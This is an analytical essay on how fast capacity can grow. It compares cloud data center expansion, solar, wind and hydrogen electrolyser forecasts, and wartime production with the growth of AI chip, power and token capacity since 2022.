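Data center capacity grew about 1.2× a year, which could reflect either how fast companies could build or how much capacity customers wanted. The evidence mostly points to demand.

Capital spending moved too erratically to reflect a physical limit. Growth fell from 43% in 2018 to 1% in 2019, partly because Apple spent much less, but even data center spending rose only 11% that year. Builders and equipment makers that had just handled a record year could presumably have handled another large increase.

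Hyperscalers weren't short of money either. They spent just over 7% of their revenue on capital projects in 2017, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Capex Reached $22 billion in Q4 and is Still Growing Rapidly* (2018). In 2022 AWS made an operating profit of $22.8 billion on sales of $80.1 billion, so Amazon had good reason to build data centers for any customer it could find.

Sales also slowed when customers became more cautious. While the pandemic pushed work and shopping online, AWS grew 34% a year over the two years to early 2022, according to Amazon. By the last quarter of 2022, its annual growth had fallen to 20%, the slowest since Amazon began reporting AWS separately. Digital Commerce 360 reported that Amazon's chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, expected growth to slow further in 2023. In Vanguard's figures, hyperscalers' capital spending then fell slightly,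 from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023. If a shortage of capacity had been limiting AWS's sales, weaker demand would have shortened the queue of customers before it reduced sales growth.

Some places did run into supply limits. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022. In July 2022 the utility Dominion Energy warned developers in part of Loudoun County, Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centers, that its power lines could not yet serve new data centers. But operators could often build elsewhere, because many cloud services work well hundreds of miles from their users.

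The US power supply as a whole was rarely under pressure. American data centers' electricity use hardly rose between 2010 and 2016, and from 2018 to 2023 it rose each year by about 20 terawatt-hours, equivalent to 2.3 gigawatts of additional continuous demand. The cloud's growth is therefore a poor guide to how fast utilities can connect new data centers when many companies want power at once.

Spending accelerated once demand for AI arrived. Hyperscalers' quarterly capital spending rose almost 180% in the three years to the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025). That is 1.41× a year, compared with 1.22× from 2017 to 2022, so the earlier pace was not the fastest that spending could grow.

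Power capacity accelerated much less. It doubled in the four years to the end of 2023, or 1.19× a year, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit the Thousand Mark* (2024). Synergy later reported that it had more than quadrupled between early 2018 and the third quarter of 2025. If it also grew 1.19× a year in 2018 and 2019, quadrupling would have required growth of about 1.22× a year after 2023. Since capacity more than quadrupled, the true figure is higher, but probably not by much.

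Much of the extra money went into AI chips, which cost far more per megawatt than ordinary servers, and new buildings take a year or two to appear in the figures. The cloud's growth before 2023 understates how fast companies could expand data centers, but by less than the jump in spending suggests.

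## Wind, solar and wartime production as tests of growth limits

Cloud companies built to match customer demand, so their history doesn't show how fast they could have built. Energy researchers have looked for growth limits more directly, because future warming depends partly on how quickly clean energy can replace fossil fuels. They have used records of past growth to develop rules and forecasts, several of which are now old enough to check.

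### Two laws of energy growth

In 2009 Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, who worked on long-term scenarios at the oil company Shell, published two "laws" of energy growth in *Nature*. According to slides from the National Academies, the first is that a new energy technology grows tenfold per decade, or 26% a year, for a few decades. The second is that once the technology supplies about 1% of the world's energy, its growth becomes linear, with roughly the same capacity added every year until it settles at some share of the market.

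Energy equipment typically lasts 25 to 50 years, so owners need to replace only 2–4% of it each year, and they are reluctant to scrap plants that still work. Manufacturers also don't want to build factories that will stand idle after a boom.

A 2020 blog post by Shell, which draws on a conversation with Haigh, illustrates the problem of idle factories. In its scenario, solar panels last 35 years and eventually supply all the world's energy. If solar kept growing exponentially, it would reach that point by 2040, but by then factories could make 18,000 gigawatts of panels a year, twice as much as three years earlier. Most of the factories would immediately have nothing to do. Investors would foresee this and stop expanding at about 3,000 gigawatts a year, so solar would reach that point 30 years later.

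This is a good reason for growth to slow eventually, but not necessarily at 1% of world energy. If a technology's final stock is S gigawatts and its equipment lasts L years, manufacturers can expect to keep selling S ÷ L gigawatts a year after the boom to replace worn-out equipment. In Shell's example, the final stock is about 120,000 gigawatts, so replacement takes about 3,400 gigawatts a year, close to the 3,000 in the post.

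A stock that grows by a factor g in a year gains 1 − 1/g of its year-end size. Annual additions therefore reach the replacement level when the stock, as a share of its final size, is

1 ÷ [L × (1 − 1/g)]

With a 35-year life and a growth factor of 1.26, that happens at about 14% of the final size. A technology that ends up supplying 7% of the world's energy would reach this point when it supplied about 1%, as Kramer and Haigh's law predicts. One that ends up supplying nearly all of it could grow exponentially until it supplied about 14%. The 1% threshold therefore makes sense mainly for technologies that will stay fairly small.

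### What solar power did next

The world had 230 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015 and about 2,200 in 2024. The table compares the 2024 figure with what three constant growth rates would have produced.

| Growth after 2015 | Annual growth factor | Capacity in 2024 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Kramer and Haigh's law | 1.26× | 1,830 |
| Solar's earlier trend | 1.38× | 4,100 |
| Doubling every two years | 1.41× | 5,200 |
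| Actual | 1.29× | 2,200 |

Kramer and Haigh's rate came closest. The futurist Ray Kurzweil suggested in 2016 that solar's market share would keep doubling every two years and reach 100% in 12 years. The earlier trend comes from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a study of technology costs that assumed past growth in solar panel production would continue. It noted that most experts expected growth to slow, partly because solar power is intermittent and hard to store. Growth did slow. Solar capacity had grown roughly 1.4× a year between 2000 and 2017, according to Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2023).

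But solar power has grown faster than 26% a year. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) estimates that the energy supplied by solar panels has grown by 37% a year over about four decades, or 23-fold per decade, more than twice the law's tenfold. Wind grew by 21% a year, or about sevenfold per decade. The tenfold rule is a reasonable first guess for a new energy source, but it isn't a strict law, since solar grew faster and wind grew more slowly.

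The switch to linear growth is harder to test, because solar has only recently passed 1% of the world's energy. By Wagenvoort's figures, solar supplied about 2.4% of the world's useful energy in 2024, which is what remains after losses in power lines and equipment. At its recent growth rate, it would have passed 1% around 2021. As a share of all the energy in the world's fuels, including what engines and power plants waste as heat, solar passed 1% only around 2024.

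Annual solar additions rose from an average of roughly 110 gigawatts between 2015 and 2020 to 350 between 2020 and 2024, whereas linear growth would require them to level off. Wagenvoort finds that solar's growth through 2024 was still almost indistinguishable from exponential growth with some random variation. Wind, which became a significant energy source earlier, appeared to be starting to slow. Wind therefore fits the law better than solar, although a few years of data can't show what will happen over decades.

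The climate researcher Glen Peters has criticized the law on different grounds, arguing that older energy technologies, except nuclear power, are still growing exponentially, but more slowly because other sources crowd them out. If so, renewable energy could keep growing quickly as long as it replaces fossil fuels instead of adding to them. Peters and Haigh both expect competition for a limited market to affect growth, but Peters doesn't think this effect has to begin at any particular share.

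Wilson also looked for a historical limit in *Growth dynamics of energy technologies* and found a consistent relationship between how much a technology's capacity grew in total and how long that growth lasted. Wilson then compared this with climate researchers' scenarios for low-carbon energy. The growth in those scenarios was generally conservative by historical standards, even though it looked extremely fast.

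### The S-shaped curve

Kramer and Haigh's laws describe two separate phases, but researchers more often use one smooth curve. Growth starts out exponential, slows as the market fills and finally stops. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

C(t) = Cmax ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here C(t) is capacity at time t, Cmax is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the time at which capacity reaches half the ceiling. In yearly steps, capacity grows by approximately

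b × (1 − C ÷ Cmax)

where b = e^k − 1 is the growth rate when capacity is still tiny. The table shows a technology with a ceiling of 1,000 gigawatts and an initial growth rate of 39%.

| Capacity (GW) | Growth over the next year | Capacity added (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.6% | 4 |
| 100 | 35.1% | 35 |
| 500 | 19.5% | 98 |
| 900 | 3.9% | 35 |

The percentage growth rate falls from the start, but annual additions keep rising until the technology reaches half its ceiling. Near that midpoint, additions change little from year to year, so growth looks roughly linear.

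Early data provide very little information about a technology's ceiling. At 10 gigawatts, a technology with a ceiling of 1,000 gigawatts would grow by 38.6% in the next year, while one with a ceiling of 10,000 gigawatts would grow by 39.0%. Random variation in the data would easily hide this difference.

Wagenvoort used simulations to show that the standard ways of fitting these curves also tend to set the ceiling too low. The error can persist even after a technology has completed 30% of its growth. This may be one reason forecasters have often underestimated renewable energy.

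Better methods can reduce the problem. Wagenvoort and colleagues collected growth records for 120 mature technologies, from twelfth-century monasteries to mobile phones, and forecast each one as if its later history were unknown. They used a curve that approaches its ceiling more gradually than the logistic curve. Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its final size were typically within a factor of two of the actual outcome, sometimes many decades later.

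That is impressive, but the sample also has a selection bias, because it includes only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated final size.

The forecasts were also overconfident. In one test, the researchers supplied each technology's correct ceiling and used data up to 10% of that ceiling to predict when the technology would reach half of it. Their 90% intervals contained the right year for only 45% of the technologies. After they widened the intervals to allow for past errors, the figure rose to 76%.

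The ceiling for solar is very uncertain. Wagenvoort estimates that in 2024 solar had reached between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual size. The 90% interval for its forecast annual energy supply in 2050 is 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours, a 36-fold range. The interval for wind is only about fourfold, from 4,000 to 17,000 terawatt-hours, because wind's growth has slowed, which gives some indication of where it will end.

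### Forecasting hydrogen electrolysers

Growth in hydrogen electrolysers was much harder to project. The world had only about 0.6 gigawatts of them in 2021, mostly in small, individually built plants, so Odenweller and colleagues couldn't fit a curve to past growth. Instead, they simulated future growth from three uncertain quantities.

- **Starting capacity in 2023.** Odenweller and colleagues counted every plant that was operating or due to be finished that year. On average they also assumed that companies would complete 30% of the projects still at the feasibility-study stage. This gave a global average of 3.5 gigawatts and a minimum of 1.02.
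- **Growth rate.** They measured how fast wind and solar capacity grew in successive seven-year periods between 1995 and 2010. Around the global mean of 39% a year, half of the distribution lay between 31% and 47%, and the minimum was 15%.
- **Demand ceiling.** Hydrogen made this way had hardly any market yet, so they let the ceiling rise over time, to 254 gigawatts in 2030 and 3,600 in 2050. The 2030 figure came from announced projects and the European Union's import plans, and the 2050 figure from a scenario for reaching net-zero emissions. They assumed that investors would respond to demand five years ahead.

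The simulation applied the logistic formula with this rising ceiling:

C(t+1) = C(t) + b × C(t) × (1 − C(t) ÷ Cmax(t))

The simulation ran 10,000 times, each with a different starting capacity and growth rate. At the average values of 3.5 gigawatts and 39% a year, capacity would reach about 35 gigawatts in 2030, ignoring the small effect of the ceiling. Reaching 254 gigawatts by then from the same start would require growth of about 84% a year.

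Small differences in the growth rate compound, so the range widens quickly. In 2040, the middle half of the global simulations ran from 246 to 1,121 gigawatts. Around 2045, many simulated paths were either still low or already close to the ceiling, with few in between, so their average would be an unlikely outcome under the model.

### The check in 2023

By 2021, companies had announced enough green hydrogen projects to bring total capacity to 7.1 gigawatts in 2023. The actual total was about 0.92 gigawatts, according to Odenweller and Ueckerdt's *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, which was lower than any starting value allowed in the 2022 simulation. Odenweller and colleagues were right to discount the announcements, but their average estimate discounted them by about half, and the correct discount was 87%.

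Correcting that mistake alone delays the typical path by about four years, the time it takes to grow from 0.92 gigawatts to 3.5 at 39% a year. Starting from 0.92 gigawatts, the same growth rate gives only about 9 gigawatts in 2030.

The growth rate matched the study more closely. Capacity grew 48% in 2023, from 0.62 gigawatts to 0.92, and about 24% a year from 2021 to 2023. Both rates fall within the range the study took from wind and solar. However, two years of growth in such a small industry is weak evidence, because one large plant could change the result.

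Odenweller and Ueckerdt also followed 190 projects that companies had planned to open in 2023. The expected additions shrank each time they checked:

| When counted | Capacity due to open in 2023 (GW) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.3 |
| 2022 | 2.6 |
| 2023 | 1.0 |
| Actually opened | 0.3 |

The final figure was 7% of the first. Almost none of the capacity on the 2021 list opened on time. Companies had delayed 86% of it, and the other 14% had disappeared from the database. Even among projects that already had an investment decision or were under construction in 2022, only 8% of the capacity opened on schedule in 2023.

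Some of the delay may have been bad luck, since the pandemic had disrupted supply chains, and electricity prices and interest rates had risen. But the on-time share in 2022 was just as low, at 6%. Announcing a project can also attract attention or subsidies, so companies have reasons to publish plans they may not carry out.

### Wartime aircraft and other fast cases

Odenweller and colleagues also ran the simulation with the growth rates of their eleven fast technologies, which averaged 126% a year. The distribution extended beyond 300% because of American production in the Second World War. They left out COVID-19 vaccinations, which grew even faster, because the circumstances were so different.

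The wartime cases depended on a government that would buy almost everything factories could make. The US government also paid for many of the new plants, and in February 1942 it stopped production of civilian cars, which freed factories, steel and workers. Shipyards launched the first Liberty ship, a standardized cargo vessel, in September 1941 and built about 2,700 by 1945. They cut the average construction time from about eight months to about six weeks by repeating one design and assembling large sections in advance.

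The growth rates look less extraordinary when measured by annual output. Odenweller and colleagues measured most of their fast cases as stocks, and a stock that starts near zero grows very quickly at first. American aircraft production shows the difference. The running total below counts every aircraft built since the start of 1939, without subtracting losses.

| Year | Aircraft built (thousands) | Growth in output | Running total (thousands) | Growth in total |
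|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 6 | | 6 | |
| 1940 | 13 | 2.2× | 19 | 3.2× |
| 1941 | 26 | 2.0× | 45 | 2.4× |
| 1942 | 48 | 1.8× | 93 | 2.1× |
| 1943 | 86 | 1.8× | 179 | 1.9× |
| 1944 | 96 | 1.1× | 275 | 1.5× |

Over the five years, output grew by an average of 1.74× a year and the running total by 2.15×. Output growth had slowed sharply by 1944, and production fell by about half in 1945 as the war ended. The number of aircraft understates how much production grew, because factories increasingly built heavy bombers instead of small planes.

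The choice of endpoint can also distort comparisons. Grubler (2016) criticized a study that counted energy transitions as complete when a new technology reached 25% of the market instead of the usual 50%, which made the transitions look about twice as fast as those in earlier research.

French nuclear power and Chinese high-speed rail grew quickly in peacetime because governments paid for them and coordinated construction. France decided on a large program in 1974, and by 1990 reactors supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. In 2008 China opened its first line for trains running at 350 kilometers an hour, and by 2020 it had about 38,000 kilometers of high-speed track. Both countries repeated standard designs for more than a decade and could be confident that people would use what they built.

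Internet hosts (computers connected to the internet) and smartphones spread with much less central planning. Customers bought them one at a time, and selling another phone didn't depend on first building a power plant or a railway line. The number of internet hosts grew from about 1 million in 1992 to about 1 billion in 2014, or roughly 1.4× a year. Annual smartphone sales grew about 1.3× a year from 2007 to 2016, then leveled off as the market filled. Both products reached very large numbers because fairly ordinary growth rates lasted a long time.

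Even with growth rates from the fast cases, the electrolyser simulation gave only an 18% chance of reaching the 850 gigawatts that an International Energy Agency climate scenario required by 2030. The wartime rates are also hard to apply elsewhere. They lasted only a few years and relied on taking factories and workers from other industries, much as AI companies have taken wafers from phone makers.

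### Why solar was easier to forecast than hydrogen

Hydrogen plants are less similar to solar farms than they seemed. Factories can mass-produce both solar panels and the core of an electrolyser, but much of a hydrogen plant requires custom engineering, while a solar farm consists mostly of identical parts. Odenweller and Ueckerdt note that researchers have not found comparable failure rates for solar and wind projects.

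Having ready customers probably mattered even more. Solar farms sell electricity, which people already wanted and could receive through existing power lines. Governments had to subsidize solar while it was expensive, but they didn't have to create a market for it. Hydrogen producers need their customers to switch to new equipment, and often need pipelines or storage as well. In 2024, hydrogen made with clean electricity cost more than seven times as much as natural gas for the same energy, and many producers couldn't find buyers at that price.

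Past growth rates therefore seem most useful for technologies that already have paying customers and that builders can install in repeated units. A growth curve doesn't account for competing products or future prices, so forecasters have to estimate its ceiling from other evidence. They often set the ceiling too low for solar, while for hydrogen they relied on government targets and company announcements that were based on assumed future demand.

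A forecast for electrolysers, or for AI computing capacity, should start with equipment already in service and add only the share of announced projects that builders have completed on time in the past. Lists of planned projects show what companies hope to build, but in hydrogen those plans grew while construction fell behind. Between 2021 and 2023, the capacity that companies planned to have by 2030 rose from 161 to 422 gigawatts. Only about 3% of the 2023 total was operating, under construction or backed by a final investment decision.

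These methods give very different forecasts for 2030. The project list implies 422 gigawatts. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate that the subsidies governments had announced by September 2023 could support about 61 gigawatts without a carbon price. If capacity grew at the average rate for wind and solar, it would reach about 9 gigawatts. Reaching even 61 gigawatts would require capacity to grow by a factor of about 1.8 each year for seven years, faster than solar grew between 2000 and 2017.

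## AI computing capacity since 2022

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and orders for AI chips surged within months. The AI chips that Epoch AI counts for 2022, nearly all of them Nvidia's, add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. By January 2026 the total had passed 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

That is a 50-fold increase in three years, or about 3.8× a year, but part of it comes from gaps in the early data. The count leaves out all chips sold before 2022 and most of Google's chips from 2022. If including the missing chips doubled the starting figure, growth would be 3.0× a year. Both rates are far higher than the 1.50× a year at which long-distance fiber grew in the late 1990s.

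### Counting chips from company accounts

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates sales from revenue. If Nvidia earned $20 billion in a quarter from a chip that costs about $25,000, it sold about 800,000 of them. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and press reports to help divide the revenue among different chips. Nvidia has occasionally announced totals for its last two generations, Hopper and Blackwell, which provide a check on the estimates.

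The other companies are harder to track. Google designs its own chips (TPUs) and has mostly kept them for itself, so Epoch AI tracks them through the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Epoch AI's numbers for Amazon are the least reliable. They include exactly 125,000 Trainium2 chips for each of the first three quarters of 2024, which suggests that Epoch AI had a rough total and divided it evenly.

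In most of the 90% intervals, the high end is about twice the low end. The growth rates are probably more reliable than the numbers of chips, because a wrong guess about the average price would usually affect the estimates for different quarters in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 219,000 to 307,000 H100s and H200s (a version with more memory) in the third quarter of 2023, and 676,000 to 930,000 a year later. Sales grew about 3× whether the low figures or the high figures are right for both quarters. Combining the low figure for one quarter with the high figure for the other gives growth of 2.2× or 4.2×.

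### Why the published growth rates differ

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, based on a fitted trend (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). In October it estimated growth in the same measure at 2.5× a year since 2024. Both figures describe growth in additions to computing capacity, not in total capacity.

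The difference comes almost entirely from 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly 6×. If sales grew 6× in one year and 2.5× in each of the next two, they grew 37.5× in total, or an average of 3.35× per year. The 3.4× in Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of token capacity probably reflects the same long trend.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of the previous year. After a surge, growth in the stock usually slows later than growth in new installations.

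2.5× a year is the better estimate of the current pace. Over three years, that rate would multiply quarterly sales by 16, compared with 36 at 3.3×. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the evidence for this is not statistically significant. Any slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips, but Epoch AI notes that the company had not recorded any revenue from them by the end of its July quarter.

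### More chips or better chips

Computing power can grow because companies make more chips or because each chip is more powerful. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia make it possible to separate the two.

| Nvidia's quarterly sales | Growth, late 2022 to late 2023 | Growth, third quarter of 2023 to third quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.7× | 2.7× |
| Rated power of the chips | 4.0× | 2.6× |
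| Cost of the chips | 4.6× | 2.5× |
| H100-equivalents | 5.8× | 2.4× |

The number of chips grew equally fast in both periods. In 2023 Nvidia was also replacing the A100 with the much faster H100, so the average chip it sold became 2.2 times as powerful. That switch was complete a year later. About a quarter of the chips Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2024 were H20s, a model for the Chinese market with about 15% of an H100's computing power, which lowered the average slightly. Without them, the number of chips would have doubled and computing power would have grown by a factor of 2.3.

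The surge of 2023 was partly a change of product, so factories weren't expanding at 6× a year. The later slowdown is therefore less alarming for anyone forecasting production, but the 6× is also a poor guide to how fast the supply chain can grow.

New chip generations still add a lot of computing power when they arrive. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65% between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. Their total computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because Google was moving to more powerful chips. Growth in a single quarter can be misleading, however, because companies ship new products in bursts.

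### Power and spending

The 15 million H100-equivalents in service in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder. That is about 670 watts each, close to the H100's 700-watt rating, so the figure seems to cover only the chips. A whole data center draws roughly twice its chips' rated power because it also runs other server parts, the network and cooling, so the total was probably around 20 gigawatts. By July, Epoch AI was describing AI's power use as tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's.

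Power use is growing more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI tripled its data center power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about 4× a year, according to Epoch AI. This implies that efficiency improved by about a third each year. If the whole industry improved as quickly, and the computing capacity sold each year grew 2.5×, the power needed to run it would grow about 1.9× a year, a rate that American generating capacity never reached, even in the 1890s.

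Spending figures are less consistent. By mid-2026 the hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Over about three years, that is 1.6× a year, much slower than Nvidia's growth. The hyperscalers were already spending heavily on warehouses and ordinary servers, so their AI spending could have grown much faster than the total.

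AI developers' spending on computing started from a much smaller base. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's spending at 4× a year, compared with 3× for OpenAI. These companies rent much of their capacity, so adding their spending to the hyperscalers' capital spending would count many chips twice.

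Dollars are also a poor measure because buyers pay different prices. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 costs $25,000, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google pays about $13,000 per H100-equivalent for its TPU v5p because it pays only its suppliers. A shift from Nvidia's chips to TPUs could therefore reduce spending while increasing computing power.

### The largest sites

The computing power of the largest single site has risen quickly. In August 2024 the largest was Google's data center in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. A month later SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 had 100,000, and by February 2025 it had 200,000. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, reached 300,000 in June 2025. It later grew to about 700,000, with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026 the largest site was Colossus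 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, finds that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, or grown 3.3× a year. The record for power capacity has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3× a year. Computing capacity has again grown faster than power capacity because chips have become more efficient.

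The largest sites take up to two years to build. At these growth rates, a company that starts a two-year project today and wants it to be the largest when it opens needs to plan for five times the electric power and 11 times the computing power of today's largest site. It needs land, buildings and electricity first, so it doesn't have to choose all the chips at the start and can order the newest ones when the data halls are nearly ready. Fiber companies had a similar advantage because they could bury unused strands and wait for better lasers.

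The site records probably overstate industry-wide growth. Developers want very large sites for training, so they may concentrate more of their chips in one place even if their total number of chips grows more slowly. Cottier's trend is also based on only about ten observations. Epoch AI's wider database, which uses satellite images and building permits, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

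About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. China mainly lacks access to advanced chips. A shortage of power plants is unlikely to explain its smaller share, given how fast it adds generating capacity.

### Who uses the chips

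Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, a leading model developer, uses about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a ninth of the world total of 15 million.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and inference. The division matters because it is hard to tell from a developer's total computing power how many AI workers it could run. A company might use most of its chips for experiments, then move many of them to inference if customers would pay more for the output.

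A leading developer can also grow faster than the industry by renting chips that someone else would have used. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× in 2025 while the world's grew 3×, which increased its share by a third. It could keep gaining share for several years without making total capacity grow any faster. Growth at OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore a poor estimate of growth in the world's capacity for AI workers.

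### Turning computing power into tokens

H100-equivalents don't account for memory speed, which usually limits how fast a model can generate its answer. When the model processes the prompt, arithmetic speed is the limit instead, because the chips load the weights once and use them for every token.

Epoch AI used this difference to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce. The calculation starts with one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6. This model has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Every weight it uses requires a multiplication and an addition, so reading a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes about

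2 × 32 billion × 8,000 = 512 trillion operations

The rack can perform 720 quadrillion operations a second at the precision of the model's weights, so this step takes about 0.7 milliseconds. Comparing the tokens with one another brings the total to about 1 millisecond.

Writing an answer takes much longer. The weights occupy 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so loading them takes 0.87 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 loads, or 868 milliseconds. The rack can share each load among many users, but it must also read each user's KV cache, a stored record of that user's text, which adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole answer.

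Providers can do both jobs at once. While the chips wait for memory to write one group of answers, they can use their spare arithmetic to read the next group of prompts. For B users, the total time is whichever of these is longer:

arithmetic = 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

| Users served together | Arithmetic (ms) | Memory (ms) | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
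| 10 | 15 | 874 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,869 | 667,000 |

With 10 users on a rack, the arithmetic units are busy less than 2% of the time, and adding users barely slows the answers. Beyond 869 users, the arithmetic units are fully busy, so adding users only slows everyone's answers. Chips with faster arithmetic but the same memory would help a provider with 2,000 users per rack, but not one with 100.

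Providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. When memory is the bottleneck, this can triple the speed of text generation, so a rack needs fewer users to reach its maximum output.

Real systems fall well short of these theoretical speeds. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 tests of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same basic design, and found that the theory overestimated performance by a factor of five on average. The calculations fit the tests best when Epoch AI assumed that chips achieve 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and that each token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. With those corrections, Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack can produce about 400,000 tokens a second. The 27,000 racks sold by the end of 2025 could then produce 10.8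 billion tokens a second, and another 21,000 racks with the newer GB300 chips bring the total to about 20 billion.

The correction is uncertain because the largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack. But the theory was more accurate in tests with high output, so a fivefold error for a full rack seems unlikely.

### What moves the estimate

Request length has the largest effect, but most of the fortyfold gap between short and long requests comes from counting only output tokens. The last column also counts input tokens.

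| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Counting all tokens shrinks the gap to less than threefold. Long prompts still require some extra computation, because the model compares each token with the ones before it, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

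The low estimate is probably too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but an agent working on a program sends mostly the same text at each step, and the provider can save its earlier work on that text. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) describe an agentic programming benchmark in which systems reused more than 95% of this saved work. At that rate, only about 6,400 of the 128,000 tokens would need new processing. The chips would still have to read the whole saved record from memory for each new token, so long sessions would still take a lot of chip time.

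The estimate also covers only Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which had about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Adding the rest might roughly double the total, though older chips tend to do worse at inference. On the other hand, Epoch AI assumes that all these chips run only inference, while companies use many of them for training and leave others idle outside busy hours. These errors could easily cancel out, but nobody has good enough data to be sure.

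The number of AI workers also depends on the choice of model. Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, and Epoch AI guesses that it is much smaller than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship of April 2026. The same chips would produce fewer tokens with a larger model. But larger models may also need fewer tokens to finish a job, so using one could either raise or lower the number of AI workers.

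### Capacity for agents

Agentic work has grown rapidly since Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, became popular in late 2025. Quilici and colleagues report that agentic work dominated inference traffic by August 2026. Capacity for it therefore matters more than capacity for short chats.

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected computing capacity for short and long AI requests to grow at about the same rate. When it modeled the two separately, growth of 3.4× a year fit both well. The arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips was growing 3.4× a year and their memory speed 4.1×. Long requests depend more on memory, so capacity for them could grow faster for a while, but arithmetic speed would eventually limit that growth.

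In November, however, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6×, while computing power had grown only 2.6×. Agentic capacity was therefore doubling about every five and a half months, and computing power about every nine. Li used the Inference Performance Index, a new measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and introduced it in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

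The speed of the connections between chips matters because large models don't fit on one chip. Chips have to exchange partial results during each step of the calculation, and a fast chip with slow connections spends much of its time waiting for data from the others.

The two growth rates mean that the average unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. That improvement may not recur every year, because a new design can remove a bottleneck only once and the next generation may improve something else. In 2023 the average Nvidia chip became 2.2 times as powerful in a year, but by late 2024 it had stopped improving. Still, memory speed has been growing faster than arithmetic speed for more than a year, so capacity for agents will probably keep growing somewhat faster than H100-equivalents.

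### Comparing capacity with demand

Token counts are the best evidence that demand is growing faster than supply. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. The research newsletter Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. According to Epoch AI, both totals were growing about 10× a year, while inference capacity was growing 3.4× a year.

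How soon that would cause a shortage depends on whether the token counts include input as well as output. Google's figure very likely includes both. If the worldwide figure does too, it should be compared with the capacity for all tokens, which is 13 to 36 times as large. At these growth rates that ratio falls by a factor of 2.9 each year, so use would reach capacity in about two and a half to three and a half years. If all 5 billion were output tokens, use would reach the 6 billion that chips could produce with medium-length requests in about two months, and capacity for the longest requests would already be far too small.

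These counts also don't measure demand directly, because they record the tokens that providers produced, and providers can't produce more than their capacity allows. If output grew 10× while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4×, providers must have used idle chips, run smaller models or improved their software. Some of the new tokens probably took much less computing to produce than the old ones. Google also generates summaries for searches whether or not users ask for them, which adds tokens that people might not pay for.

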